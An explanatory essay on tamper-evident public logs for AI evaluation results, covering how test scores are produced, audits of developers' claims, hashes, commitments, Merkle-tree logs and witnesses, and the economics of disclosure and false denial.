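# Verifiable public logs of AI evaluation results and the cost of discrediting claims

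## AI evaluation claims and the tools for recording them

A verifiable public log of AI evaluation results is a record, open to anyone, in which developers and evaluators enter the tests they run on AI systems. Nobody can delete or rewrite an entry unnoticed. AI companies, government institutes and independent evaluators make *evaluation claims*, which are public statements about an AI system based on test results, such as that a model fails at a certain rate or lacks a dangerous capability. These claims influence procurement and regulation, yet people outside the organisation that ran a test can rarely examine it. A log should make it easier to discredit false claims and harder to discredit true ones.

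### From a test run to a published score

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines an evaluation as a test in which someone gives an AI system an input and applies grading logic to the output. Suppose a developer wants to know how often its new model helps people do harm. It writes a *test set* of 600 harmful requests, such as a request for a phishing email aimed at pensioners. A program called the *harness* sends each request to the model, stores the reply and passes it to a *grader*, which marks the reply as compliance or refusal. The harness adds up the marks, and the developer announces that the model complied with 12 of 600 harmful requests, or 2%.

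Every part of that chain can change the 12 even if the model stays the same. Six hundred blunt requests will probably draw more refusals than six hundred disguised as homework or fiction. The developer may also have tuned its prompts and settings on the same requests it later reports results for. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a frequent and serious mistake. The guidance is from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which links government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union. NAAIMES tells evaluators to tune on one set of items and report results only on another that they have not looked at.

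The harness matters most when the system under test is an *agent*, a model that uses tools and works through many steps. Anthropic distinguishes the evaluation harness, which runs the test, from the agent harness, which lets the model act, and notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and its agent harness together. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a restrictive harness can hide ability that the model has. In *PLE* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 attempted the same 85 tasks three times in each of seven agent harnesses, and the scores are listed separately for each harness. PLE restarts a run that hits a provider error before the first model call, but gives a zero to a run that ends without a gradable deliverable. The developer with the 600 requests needs a similar rule on whether to count blank replies as refusals, repeat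 those requests or leave them out.

A single model name can also refer to many configurations. NAAIMES advises evaluators to document the version, the provider, the sampling settings, the amount of reasoning allowed and whether safeguards were on. Different providers may serve the same model with significantly different capabilities, and replies vary between runs even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Safeguards could determine the result of a refusal test, since a filter that blocks harmful replies would turn many compliances into refusals.

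The grader may be code, another AI model or a person. Anthropic describes code as cheap and reproducible but brittle, model graders as flexible but in need of calibration against people, and human graders as the standard of quality, though slow and expensive. A developer with 600 free-text replies would probably use a model. If that grader wrongly flags one refusal in a hundred as compliance, about six of the twelve recorded compliances would be false alarms, and the true rate would be nearer 1%. If it instead raises no false alarms but misses one harmful reply in four, the tested model would have complied about 16 times.

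Finding such errors requires reading the *transcript*, the full record of one test run with its inputs, model outputs, tool calls and grading. Anthropic describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5, asked to book a flight, found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the test as written, although Anthropic considered its solution better for the user than the expected one. A reader could not have learned this from the score alone.

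Turning marks into a percentage also involves choices. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) cautions in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* that common ways of reporting benchmarks can mix up different notions of performance or misstate uncertainty. If the 600 requests were a random sample from a larger pool, a standard 95% confidence interval around 2% would run from about 1.1% to 3.5%. The percentage also depends on how many attempts the test allows. If the model had a 2% chance of complying with any request at each independent attempt, its chance of complying at least once in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. The reported result for the same model would then be roughly 110 requests in 600.

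The developer publishes its result in a *system card*, a document that describes a released AI system and summarises its testing. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) finds that most cards focus on the model and omit the surrounding components, such as access controls, logging and rate limits, and that only a few are updated to record later failures and fixes.

### What an outsider can check

Suppose the system card contains only the sentence about 12 of 600 requests. A reader can check the division and calculate the confidence interval. She cannot see the requests, the replies or the grader's instructions, and she does not know which version of the model was tested or how many times the developer ran the test before reporting a number. If she writes 600 requests of her own and the model complies with 45, she learns something about the model but hardly refutes the claim, because the developer can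 reply that her requests were harder or her grader stricter. The sentence also gives an honest developer no evidence to show a sceptic.

Evaluation claims can also be worded too broadly, which more data cannot fix. A press release might turn "the model complied with 12 of these 600 requests" into the much broader claim that "the model is safe". *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), proposes asking what exactly someone claims, what they tested and whether the two match. Its main example is GPQA, a respected set of science questions whose results people often cite to support inflated claims about reasoning. The brief focuses on claims about capability, but its method is also intended for claims about risk. Under this method, the narrow statement about 600 requests would be a candidate for checking, while the broad claim of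 safety would need much more evidence before being accepted.

The developer should already have much of what the outsider lacks. NAAIMES considers summary scores insufficient on their own and tells evaluators to keep full logs, including a separate log of what the judging model did, along with the model version, the provider, the exact state of the code and all relevant settings. It also calls for a label on each log that distinguishes debugging runs from the final test. The guidance is mainly about capability tests and formally excludes refusal tests like the one in the example, but the listed items apply equally to both. However, an evaluator can follow the guidance fully without publishing any logs, because it only covers what evaluators retain.

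Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, audited 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers. It used a six-field rubric to score whether a reader could validate each claim with only the information released alongside it. Only 21% of the claims, about 13, were directly verifiable. The others failed mainly because of ambiguous wording, incomplete description of the test protocol and lack of access to the relevant evaluation context. The bare sentence about 12 of 600 requests would fail for all three reasons, because a reader does not know what counts as "complied", how the developer ran the test or what the requests were.

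The 21% figure is tentative because Chaudhury, the sole author, designed the rubric himself and presents the audit as a proof of concept. With 61 claims, changing six verdicts could shift the result by about ten percentage points. The audit measured whether readers could check the claims, so a claim that fails the rubric may still be true.

A second audit, Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, rated 412 claims on a three-point scale. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and 24 reports from the HELM benchmark project. Mahule found 38.1% of the claims well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. Mahule's "well supported" and Chaudhury's "directly verifiable" are different standards applied to different documents, so the 38% and 21% figures are not directly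 comparable. In both audits, most claims fell short of the standard.

The idea that AI developers should make checkable claims goes back at least to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), which grew out of a 2019 workshop. The paper observed that many AI organisations had adopted ethics principles, but outsiders had little means of telling whether the organisations kept to them. It proposed that developers make *verifiable claims*, statements precise enough to be falsified and open to evidence about whether they are likely to be true. One of its ten recommendations asked standards bodies to develop requirements for audit trails, which are traceable logs of how a system works and, where possible, of how its makers designed and tested it. The paper compared audit trails with the flight data recorders in commercial aircraft, but considered audit trails for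 AI not yet mature. In January 2026, NIST's draft guidance *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* still described consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

### Hashes, signatures, commitments and timestamps

Publishing more detail helps only if readers can tell that it is unaltered. A developer that releases its transcripts after a dispute begins could have edited them first. Four cryptographic tools, all in everyday use elsewhere, address this problem.

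A *hash* is a short string calculated from the contents of a file. The common hash function SHA-256 turns "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 characters beginning 185f8db3. Anyone who has the file can repeat the calculation and get the same string, and nobody knows a feasible way to make a different file with the same hash. If the developer publishes the hash of the file that holds its 600 transcripts, and somebody later changes one reply from compliance to refusal, the file will no longer match the published hash.

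Hashes already appear in evaluation work. NAAIMES calls for evaluators to record a "code commit hash", which is a fingerprint of the exact state of the test software. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of AI question-answering systems, includes a hash of its report and a ledger that links each numerical claim to a line in a frozen file of results. A matching hash shows that a reader has the same file as everyone else, but the file may still contain mistakes. The paper discloses that independent human sign-off of the ledger's rows is still pending.

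A *digital signature* links a file to whoever vouches for it. The signer holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Suppose an outside evaluator signs a file that reads "12 of 600". Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that text, but not that the evaluator counted correctly. If the developer changes the text to "2 of 600", the check fails. The evaluator also cannot easily deny having signed the file without claiming that someone stole the key.

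A *commitment* lets someone fix a document now and reveal it later. Before the test, the developer writes down "we will release the model only if it complies with fewer than 3% of requests", adds a long random string and publishes the hash of the whole. Readers can't learn the threshold from the hash. After the test, the developer reveals the sentence and the random string, and readers recompute the hash to check that the threshold hasn't changed. The developer therefore cannot claim that the threshold was 5%. Without the random string, a rival could guess the threshold early by hashing the same sentence with 1%, 2% and 3% in turn until one result matched.

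A *timestamp* shows that a file existed by a certain date. A computer's own date for a file proves little, because the owner can change it. The developer therefore sends the hash of its transcripts to an independent timestamping service on 3 March, and the service signs the hash together with the date without seeing the transcripts. When the developer publishes its 2% on 10 April, readers can confirm that the transcripts it produces are the ones that existed on 3 March. The file could still be a year older than its timestamp. A developer could also timestamp the results of five runs and later reveal only the most flattering.

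Together these tools make a record *tamper-evident*, which is a weaker property than *tamper-proof*. Like the foil seal on a medicine bottle, they can reveal tampering but can't prevent it. Whoever controls the developer's servers can still overwrite or delete the 600 transcripts, and the hash can't restore them. Others can use the published hash to detect that the file has changed or gone missing, but only if somebody kept a copy of the hash where the developer could not reach it and someone checks the file against it. To make thousands of results from many developers as easy to track as one, public logs combine their hashes into a single hash with a structure called a Merkle tree.

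## What it costs to discredit a claim, with and without a record

The *cost of discrediting* a claim is the money, time, access and reputation a critic must spend to make a given audience stop relying on it. The audience matters because a customer may drop a model after one hostile article, while a regulator may want transcripts and expert testimony first. The cost should also depend on whether the claim is true. A good record makes it hard to discredit the developer's published count of 12 compliances in 600 requests if that is what it found, and easy if it actually found 60.

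Without a record, the cost of discrediting a true claim and the cost of discrediting a false one tend to rise and fall together. Whether a critic knows that the developer changed the number or invents the accusation, the critic can do little more than publish it. An audience that distrusts developers will probably believe the accusation in either case, and an audience that trusts them will reject it in either case. A record is useful to the extent that it makes false claims easier to discredit than true ones.

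### Defensible and contestable claims

Research on voting machines has names for the properties a record needs to do this. *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters* (Appel, DeMillo and Stark, 2020) calls a voting system *contestable* if a software fault that changes the outcome can always produce public evidence that the outcome is untrustworthy. It calls a system *defensible* if, whenever the reported outcome is correct, officials can generate convincing public evidence that it is. The paper does not count anyone's word alone as public evidence. Its main example is a touchscreen machine that prints a paper ballot. A voter who chose candidate A and finds B on the paper knows that something went wrong, but she cannot prove it because nobody else saw her touch the screen. If the machine worked properly and someone falsely claims that it didn't, officials cannot prove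 the claim false.

The same definitions apply to AI evaluation. A claim is defensible if, when it is true, its maker can produce public evidence that it is true. It is contestable if, when it is false, critics can produce public evidence that it is false. On its own, the claim about 12 of 600 requests is neither. If the developer publishes all 600 requests and replies but never signed or timestamped them, the claim becomes contestable but not defensible. A critic can look for harmful replies that the grader marked as refusals, but the developer cannot show that it didn't write the replies after the evaluation.

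A critic's evidence should not depend on the developer's cooperation. In *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable*, Tiltack, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose a protocol for publishing claims prepared with the help of AI. They call a claim "independently challengeable" if a reader can reconstruct and contest its recorded basis without needing an unrecorded link that only its producer could supply. The protocol has not been evaluated in the field, and they stress that a valid record does not make a claim true.

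Computer scientists have built systems in which an honest party can always refute a false accusation. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes one for networks whose computers belong to organisations that may not trust each other. Each computer logs every message it sends or receives, and attaches a signed hash of its log to each message. Other computers, called its witnesses, fetch the log, feed the recorded inputs into a reference copy of the software and compare the outputs with those in the log. A mismatch is proof that any other computer can verify, and the faulty machine is then *exposed*. A machine that does not answer is only *suspected*, and can clear itself by answering. Their paper *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection* describes the aim as resolving "he-said-she-said situations", in which two machines accuse each other of failing.

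PeerReview guarantees that no honest machine ever exposes another honest machine. To catch every fault that affects an honest machine, it also needs at least one honest witness for each faulty machine. An AI evaluation cannot copy this design completely, because replay works only if the same inputs always give the same outputs, and an AI model's replies vary between runs. If a critic resends the 600 requests and counts 15 compliances, that doesn't show that the published count of 12 was wrong. Witnesses could replay the tally exactly, and also the grading if the grader is ordinary code, but they could compare the model's replies only statistically.

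PeerReview also cannot easily tell whether a machine reports the outside world correctly. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. The same problem arises if a developer writes false transcripts and then logs them, because the log preserves whatever the developer enters.

### Five attacks on a reported result

A critic can attack the developer's 2% figure in five main ways. The table below compares what each attack requires of the critic with what defending a true claim requires of the developer. In the table, a developer with a record logged a commitment to the test set before the run and a hash of the transcripts after it, then later released the test set and the transcripts. The entries come from reasoning about the invented example, not from measurements.

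| Accusation | Without a record | With a record |
|---|---|---|
| The developer never ran the test | Critic: one post to accuse, an inside source to prove it. Developer: an audit, because files that appear after the accusation prove little. | Critic: minutes to look for an entry. Developer: a link to an entry that predates the accusation. |
| Someone changed the numbers later | Critic: an old copy of the results, if one exists. Developer: the word of its own staff. | Critic and developer: seconds to recompute a hash. |
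| The developer tested another model | Critic: paid queries to the released model, with unclear results. Developer: access for an outsider to the model itself. | Critic: the same queries, with a named version to compare. Developer: further evidence that the released model is that version. |
| The developer published the best of many runs | Critic: an inside source. Developer: no available proof that other runs did not happen. | Critic: minutes to count the entries. Developer: a link to the same count, which covers only logged runs. |
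| The test does not measure what the developer claims | Critic: weeks to build a test of her own. Developer: argument. | Critic: days to read the requests and replies. Developer: argument, with evidence that both sides can cite. |

A record helps most against the charge that someone changed the numbers later. Anyone can run the check and get the same answer, but it covers only what the developer logged. Tiltack and colleagues describe a failure they call "silent epistemic promotion", in which staff approve one version of a claim, someone edits the wording, and the evidence and approval still refer to the earlier version. Suppose the developer logs its transcripts but publishes the claim only on its website. It could later change "12 of 600 requests in English" to "12 of 600 requests", and every hash would still match. The log entry should therefore include the exact wording of the claim.

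The charge that the developer never ran the test is harder to settle. A timestamp shows that the file existed by a certain date, but a language model could have written 600 plausible refusals without the tested model ever receiving a request. Logging fabricated results is riskier than publishing a false claim without a log, because it commits the developer to hundreds of details that a former employee or a later test might contradict. Fabrication is still possible unless an outside evaluator ran the test or secure hardware signed a statement of which software produced the replies. A missing entry is weak evidence against the developer unless the developer had promised to log every test of this kind.

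If the critic suspects that the developer tested another model, she can send the 600 requests to the released one. If she counts 30 compliances, chance alone would rarely produce such a gap from the reported count, but the developer may have changed a filter since the test or may serve several versions under one name. A log entry can include a hash of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. However, a customer who uses the model over the internet never receives the weights, so cannot recompute the hash. The developer also needs to prove that the model it serves is the logged one.

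A charge of selective reporting is especially hard for an honest developer to rebut, because the developer cannot prove that it made no other runs. A log helps if the developer must make an entry before each run, since critics can then count the entries, though they still cannot see runs made outside the log.

The dispute over whether a test measures what the developer claims is mainly about judgement. Haeberlen and colleagues similarly distinguish the letter of a protocol from its spirit. PeerReview cannot expose a freeloader who offers no space to a storage-sharing network if the network's rules allow it. Likewise, a developer could log 600 easy requests and follow every procedure. The record would let a critic show that the requests were easy, but people would still have to decide whether an easy test supports the claim.

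In this last dispute, a record may even make a true claim easier to discredit. A hostile reader with 600 transcripts can quote the worst reply and ignore the rest. The developer can point to the other 599, but many people who see the quotation will not read them.

### How a check changes an audience's belief

An example with invented numbers shows how much an accusation and a check should move a reasonable audience. Suppose the audience believes that 700 of 1,000 published results are unaltered and 300 are altered, so at first it is 70% sure that any one result is unaltered. Critics accuse half of the unaltered results and 80% of the altered ones, which makes 350 and 240 accusations. Since 350 of the 590 accused results are unaltered, an accusation should lower the audience's belief in a result from 70% to 59%. An honest developer who is accused therefore loses 11 percentage points of the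 audience's belief, though the critic may have spent nothing on the accusation.

Now a reader compares the accused result with the log, which takes little effort. Suppose that an unaltered result always passes this check and that an altered one passes 1% of the time, perhaps because the reader makes a mistake. All 350 unaltered results pass, along with about 2 of the 240 altered ones, so a pass should raise belief that the result is unaltered to 99%. The other 238 or so altered results fail, and because no unaltered result does, a failed check should reduce that belief to zero.

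The outcome is much worse if half of all alterations happen before logging. The log then holds the hash of an already altered file for 120 of the 240 altered results, so all 120 pass. About one of the other 120 also passes. Of the roughly 471 results that pass, 350 are unaltered, so the audience's belief rises only to 74%, from the 70% it held before anyone made an accusation.

The developer would do better to log each transcript as the test produces it than to use a stronger hash. Immediate logging leaves less time for alterations beforehand, and if only one alteration in ten came before logging, a pass would raise belief to 93%. With a stronger hash, belief after a pass would still be 74%, even if the 1% error rate fell to zero.

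A record may also deter accusations against unaltered results. If critics expect a quick refutation and care about their reputations, they may accuse only 10% of unaltered results instead of 50%. Critics would then accuse 70 unaltered results and 240 altered ones, so an accusation alone would lower belief that a result is unaltered from 70% to 23%. Honest developers would face fewer accusations, but each one would do more damage until somebody ran the check.

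### Why developers disclose results or stay silent

Everything so far assumes that the developer agreed to keep a record. Economists study a similar choice in *persuasion games*, in which sellers choose what verifiable information to show buyers. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed what is now called *unravelling*, in which buyers can infer a seller's quality from its silence. Suppose that five developers have models that comply with 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10% of harmful requests. Buyers know these five figures but not which belongs to whom. If every developer stays silent, buyers assume the average of 6% for each. The developers at 2% and 4% gain by publishing their results. The remaining three average 8%, so the developer at 6% publishes too. The last two average 9%, so the developer at 8% also publishes. Buyers then know that the silent developer's model complies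 with 10%.

The argument holds only if buyers know that every developer has a result and treat silence with suspicion. They must also be able to verify what developers publish, or at least know that someone will detect and punish a false report. AI evaluations often fail this last condition. In Chaudhury's audit, readers could directly verify only about a fifth of the claims. If any developer can publish "2%" without evidence, a developer that really achieved 2% gains little by saying so.

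Publishing must also take little money or work. Milgrom's later article, *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2009), examines whether sellers will do too much or too little testing and reporting when both are costly. A developer that must clean up and release 600 transcripts may reasonably decide that a slightly better reputation is not worth the work.

Developers with bad results can also benefit from silence when buyers do not know whether a developer has any evidence, a case that Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. If we add five developers that never ran the test, and buyers expect 6% from an untested model, the developers that found 8% and 10% can keep quiet and pass as untested. Buyers then expect an average of about 6.9% from the seven silent developers, which is lower than either hidden result. The developer at 6% still publishes because its result is better than that average.

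If a log reveals only that a test took place, developers can no longer hide a bad result by appearing untested. Buyers can now separate the five developers without an entry from the two that have an entry but no published result. Those two average 9%, so the developer at 8% publishes its result, and buyers correctly assume 10% for the other. The log has raised their estimate for the worst model from 6.9% to 10%.

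In PeerReview's terms, a developer that logs a test and never reveals the result is suspected but not exposed. It may have a good reason for withholding the result, such as test requests that would be dangerous to publish. But it can no longer say that it has no result to share, and a buyer or regulator can ask for the reason. This works only if the developer logs the test before it knows the outcome. If it runs the test privately and logs it only when the result is good, it can still claim to have no result to share when the result is bad.

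Checks also cost money, so buyers must choose which claims to check. In Robert Townsend's 1979 model of costly verification, a lender can learn a borrower's true earnings only by paying for an audit. The lender saves money by auditing only when the borrower reports earnings too low to repay the loan in full, since a dishonest borrower would report low earnings. In AI evaluations, flattering results are the suspicious ones. If the developer has promised to release its model only if the result is below 3%, a check is worth more when it reports 2.8% than when it reports 20%.

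Buyers can deter false reports without checking every favorable one. Suppose a false result earns the developer $1 million if nobody notices and costs it $10 million if somebody does. Lying loses money on average once the chance of detection exceeds one in eleven, or about 9%. If a record makes each check cheaper, buyers can reach that chance of detection for more claims on the same budget. The penalty matters as much as the log, because checks don't deter a developer that loses nothing when caught.

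A record can also make lying itself harder and riskier. In Navin Kartik's 2009 model of lying costs, a speaker who faces a larger penalty for a bigger lie still exaggerates, and a listener who expects this discounts what he hears. Without a record, a developer that counted 60 compliances can simply publish 12. If there is a record, the developer must also produce 600 transcripts that fit the false count, the date and the model's known behaviour, and it leaves evidence that a court could use years later. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) asks whether trust in AI should rest on goodwill or on mechanisms that leave deception "harder and more costly", and argues for tamper-evident records and tests that third parties can repeat.

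### The liar's dividend

Developers can also dismiss true evidence. Suppose an employee leaks a transcript in which the model writes the phishing email aimed at pensioners, and the developer calls the transcript a fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the benefit of such a denial the *liar's dividend* in *Deep Fakes*, their 2019 article on realistic synthetic recordings. An essay from the Brennan Center, a policy institute, explains the theory that as people learn how realistic fakes have become, they find it more plausible that a genuine recording is fake. If the developer had already logged a hash of the leaked transcript, anyone could check the transcript against it, and a match would defeat the denial. The same check would work against a rival who falsely called the developer's transcripts fake.

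Schellmann and Kshirsagar (2026) argue in *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* that faking is getting cheaper, while verification can be expensive and slow, and "dismissing something true is nearly free". In July 2026 a fake photograph of the US senator Mitch McConnell on life support spread online. Detection tools eventually identified it by an invisible watermark from an AI generator. A few days later McConnell's office released an authentic photograph, and no tool could prove that it was genuine. In the terms of the voting research, critics could contest the fake, but McConnell's office could not defend the real photograph. The article gives no figures for either cost.

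*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested the idea in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults. Each participant read or watched a real story about one of four former politicians who had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others saw the politician falsely claim that the story was misinformation. In one version of the claim, the politician stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and in another, the politician blamed political opponents.

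For stories in text, the two versions raised support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations. In the first experiment, about 44% of participants who read a text story and saw no response disagreed that they would support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a claim of misinformation. Only one of four tests of claims that a video was fake found an effect, of 0.14 standard deviations, for the version that blamed opponents. That experiment ran just after the 2022 US elections, when partisan feeling may have been unusually strong. The larger effects for text may be more relevant to AI evaluations, because a transcript is text.

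In a separate experiment, falsely alleging misinformation produced 0.10 standard deviations more support than an apology, but its advantage over a simple denial was not statistically significant. Some of the dividend may therefore be the ordinary benefit of denial.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, did find an effect for video. In early 2024 they showed participants genuine clips of two US state politicians slurring their speech and suggested that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deep fake. On a seven-point scale, those who read the false claim rated the politicians' leadership ability at 4.39 and 4.07, compared with 2.97 and 3.01 among those who read the apology. The sample was only 182 people in Germany, mostly students. An apology also admits the fault, so the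 gap reflects both the benefit of lying and the damage from confessing.

Both sets of experiments leave it unclear how much a proof of authenticity would help. When Schiff and colleagues compared a claim of misinformation with silence, belief in the story fell significantly only in their last experiment, which used a clearer question. In that experiment, the share of participants who believed the politician had really made the remark fell from 44% to about 35%. In the other three experiments with this comparison, support generally rose after text stories without a significant fall in belief. A claim of misinformation also lowered belief by 0.33 standard deviations compared with an apology, but probably because an apology confirms the story. In an exploratory analysis, Grohmann and colleagues estimated that participants' belief that the video was fake accounted for 0.20 of the total effect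 of 1.22 points, or about a sixth. A matching hash can correct a false belief about a transcript, but it may not change the minds of people who simply like a developer that fights back. Regulators and large customers may respond more to proof than participants like these, but neither study tested them.

Schiff and colleagues tested a correction in one case. They added a fact-check that rejected the politician's claim of misinformation, and his gain in support disappeared. This is weak evidence because the gain had been only 0.08 standard deviations and of borderline significance. The participants also saw the story and the response almost at once, whereas real corrections may arrive much later. A developer or critic can answer almost at once only if the log entry already exists when the dispute begins.

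## How an append-only public log works

A log entry can settle a dispute only if the organisation that runs the log, its *operator*, cannot secretly change or remove the entry. A critic has no reason to assume the operator is honest, especially if it does business with the developer. Public logs therefore supply short proofs that readers can check on their own computers. The main technique, a tree of hashes, goes back to Ralph Merkle's 1979 doctoral thesis, and web browsers have relied on it since the 2010s.

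### From a hash chain to a Merkle tree

The simplest append-only record is a *hash chain*. The operator hashes the first entry, then hashes each later entry together with the previous hash, so each hash depends on every entry up to that point. Suppose a chain holds eight entries, and entry 6 is the developer's record that its model complied with 12 of 600 harmful requests. If someone changes 12 to 2, the sixth, seventh and eighth hashes all change. A reader who noted the eighth hash earlier can recompute the chain and see that the eighth hash no longer matches.

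Long chains are slow to check. To confirm that entry 6 belongs to a chain of a million entries, a reader has to repeat almost a million steps. Even if each step needs only a 32-byte hash of the entry, she must download about 32 megabytes to check one record.

A *Merkle tree* cuts this to a few hashes. The operator hashes each of the eight entries, which gives h1 to h8. It then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, so h5 and h6 produce h56. It repeats this until one hash remains, the *root*, which depends on all eight entries.

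| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Root | h12345678 |
| Halves | h1234, h5678 |
| Pairs | h12, h34, h56, h78 |
| Entries | h1, h2, h3, h4, h5, h6 (the developer's record), h7, h8 |

*RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies such a tree for Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. The log puts a 0 byte in front of every entry and a 1 byte in front of every pair of hashes before hashing them. Without these different prefixes, someone could join h5 and h6 into one string and pass it off as a log entry, because its hash, h56, is already in the tree.

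### Proofs of inclusion and consistency

An *inclusion proof* is a short list of hashes showing that an entry is in the log. For the developer's record, the list is h5, h78 and h1234. The reader hashes the record herself to get h6. She combines h5 with h6 to get h56, then h56 with h78 to get h5678, and finally h1234 with h5678. If the result equals the root that the operator published, the record is in the log. If the developer had given her a version that reads "2 of 600", her first hash would be wrong and so would her final result. The operator could not make the false version pass by sending different hashes, because that would require finding a second input that produces an existing hash.

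Doubling the log's size adds one hash to the proof. For a log of about a million entries (2²⁰), the proof contains 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. For a billion entries, it contains about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

A *consistency proof* shows that a later log contains the earlier one unchanged. Suppose a reader saved the root when the log had eight entries, and the log now has twelve. The operator sends her a single hash that covers entries 9 to 12. She combines it with her saved root, and the result should equal the new root. If the operator had altered entry 6, the hash of the first eight entries would have changed, and no hash the operator could send would make the calculation work.

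The proof is longer if the reader saved the root when the log had six entries, the newest being the developer's record. That root was the hash of h1234 and h56. To connect it to the eight-entry log, she needs h1234, h56 and h78. The first two let her rebuild the old root, and all three let her rebuild the new one. Since both calculations use the same h1234 and h56, the first six entries must be identical in both logs. By Laurie and colleagues' formula, a consistency proof for a log of a million entries never needs more than 21 hashes.

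### Checkpoints and the promise to include an entry

These proofs are only as reliable as the root the reader checks them against, so the operator publishes *checkpoints*, which are signed statements of the log's size and root at one moment. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019), a technical essay on log design, recommends that a reader's software store the latest checkpoint it has seen, accept a newer one only after checking a consistency proof, and require an inclusion proof for every record it relies on. The operator can disown a signed checkpoint only by claiming that somebody broke into its systems.

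Checkpoints can also threaten a reader's privacy. If an operator issued a new checkpoint for every request, it could recognise a returning reader by the one she had saved. Laurie and colleagues therefore require each log to declare a maximum number of checkpoints per period and keep to it. The same rule would benefit a journalist looking into one developer's entries.

Adding an entry and signing a new root takes time, so many operators first answer a submission with a signed promise to include it. In Certificate Transparency this promise is called a *signed certificate timestamp*, and the operator must add the entry within the log's *maximum merge delay*. That delay is conventionally 24 hours, according to the certificate authority Let's Encrypt (Aas, 2025, *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*). Suppose the developer submits its record at 9:00 on 3 March. The record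 can be missing at noon without the operator having done anything wrong, but if it is still missing at 9:01 on 4 March, the signed promise is evidence against the operator.

The delay is awkward for evaluations because a developer that must log its test plan before running the test could finish the test before the plan is in the log. If the operator then loses the submission, an honest developer has the operator's promise but no log entry. Newer logs avoid this by making the submitter wait until the entry is in the tree. Let's Encrypt's new logs and the latest version of Rekor, a log of software signatures, both work this way. Rekor takes a few seconds to respond, which should not matter for a test that lasts hours.

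### Split views, gossip and witnesses

An operator can pass every check so far and still deceive people by keeping two logs, which is called a *split view*. For example, an operator colluding with the developer could show buyers a log in which entry 6 reads "12 of 600" and show a regulator one in which it reads "60 of 600". Each log would have its own root, checkpoints and valid proofs. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that the checks in their specification do not catch this, and conclude that readers must treat each log as a trusted third party until other mechanisms can detect split views.

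The deception is hard to sustain. Once a buyer's software has accepted one version of the log, it will reject any later checkpoint inconsistent with that version, so the operator must maintain both logs and never send anyone a checkpoint from the wrong one. As *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* points out, a single comparison between a victim and another reader would expose the inconsistency.

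*Gossip* makes such comparisons routine. Readers swap the checkpoints they have seen, either directly or through a shared service. If two signed checkpoints both cover eight entries but have different roots, they are proof of misconduct that anyone can verify. If the checkpoints have different sizes, readers can ask for a consistency proof, which the operator can't produce if the logs conflict. But gossip detects misconduct only after the fact, and only if the victims eventually compare checkpoints. Buyers in one country and a regulator in another may never do so.

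A *witness*, an independent party that countersigns the log's checkpoints, catches the problem earlier. It keeps the last checkpoint it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. Readers ignore any checkpoint without enough countersignatures. A witness that has signed the log with "12 of 600" will refuse to sign the log with "60 of 600", because the operator cannot prove that one extends the other. Unlike the witnesses in PeerReview, which rerun another computer's software, a log's witnesses never need to read or understand the entries. Each could store one checkpoint per log and check proofs of less than a kilobyte.

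The number of countersignatures required determines how many witnesses must collude to create a split view. Suppose readers accept a checkpoint only if three of five witnesses have signed it. Two conflicting checkpoints then need six signatures, so at least one witness must cheat by signing both. If readers require four of five, the operator needs eight signatures, and at least three witnesses must cheat. The stricter rule makes the log less reliable, because readers can't accept new checkpoints while two witnesses are offline. Either rule offers less protection if the witnesses aren't independent. If all five run on one cloud provider's machines, a single break-in might be enough to create a split view.

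### What an entry proves and what it leaves open

transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs*, an article from a project that builds logging software, distinguishes four checks that people call "verifying a log". Readers can check that an entry is included, that the log has only grown, that everyone sees the same entries, and that the entries themselves contain no sign of wrongdoing. If somebody performs the first three, nobody needs to trust the operator. The article warns that people often do only some of the checks and believe that they have verified the log.

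Passing the first three checks shows that the developer's record existed by a certain time and has not changed since. The date on the entry may not be reliable evidence of that time, because Laurie and colleagues let operators add entries out of chronological order, and an operator colluding with the developer could write a false date. The earliest checkpoint that outsiders saved and that covers the entry is firmer evidence. If a witness countersigned and dated such a checkpoint on 3 March, the record existed by then, whatever date the operator gave it.

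A false record passes the same checks, so somebody has to read the entries to catch it. transparency.dev compares an unread log to a shop's security cameras whose screens nobody is watching. The footage may help reconstruct a theft later, but it will not prevent it.

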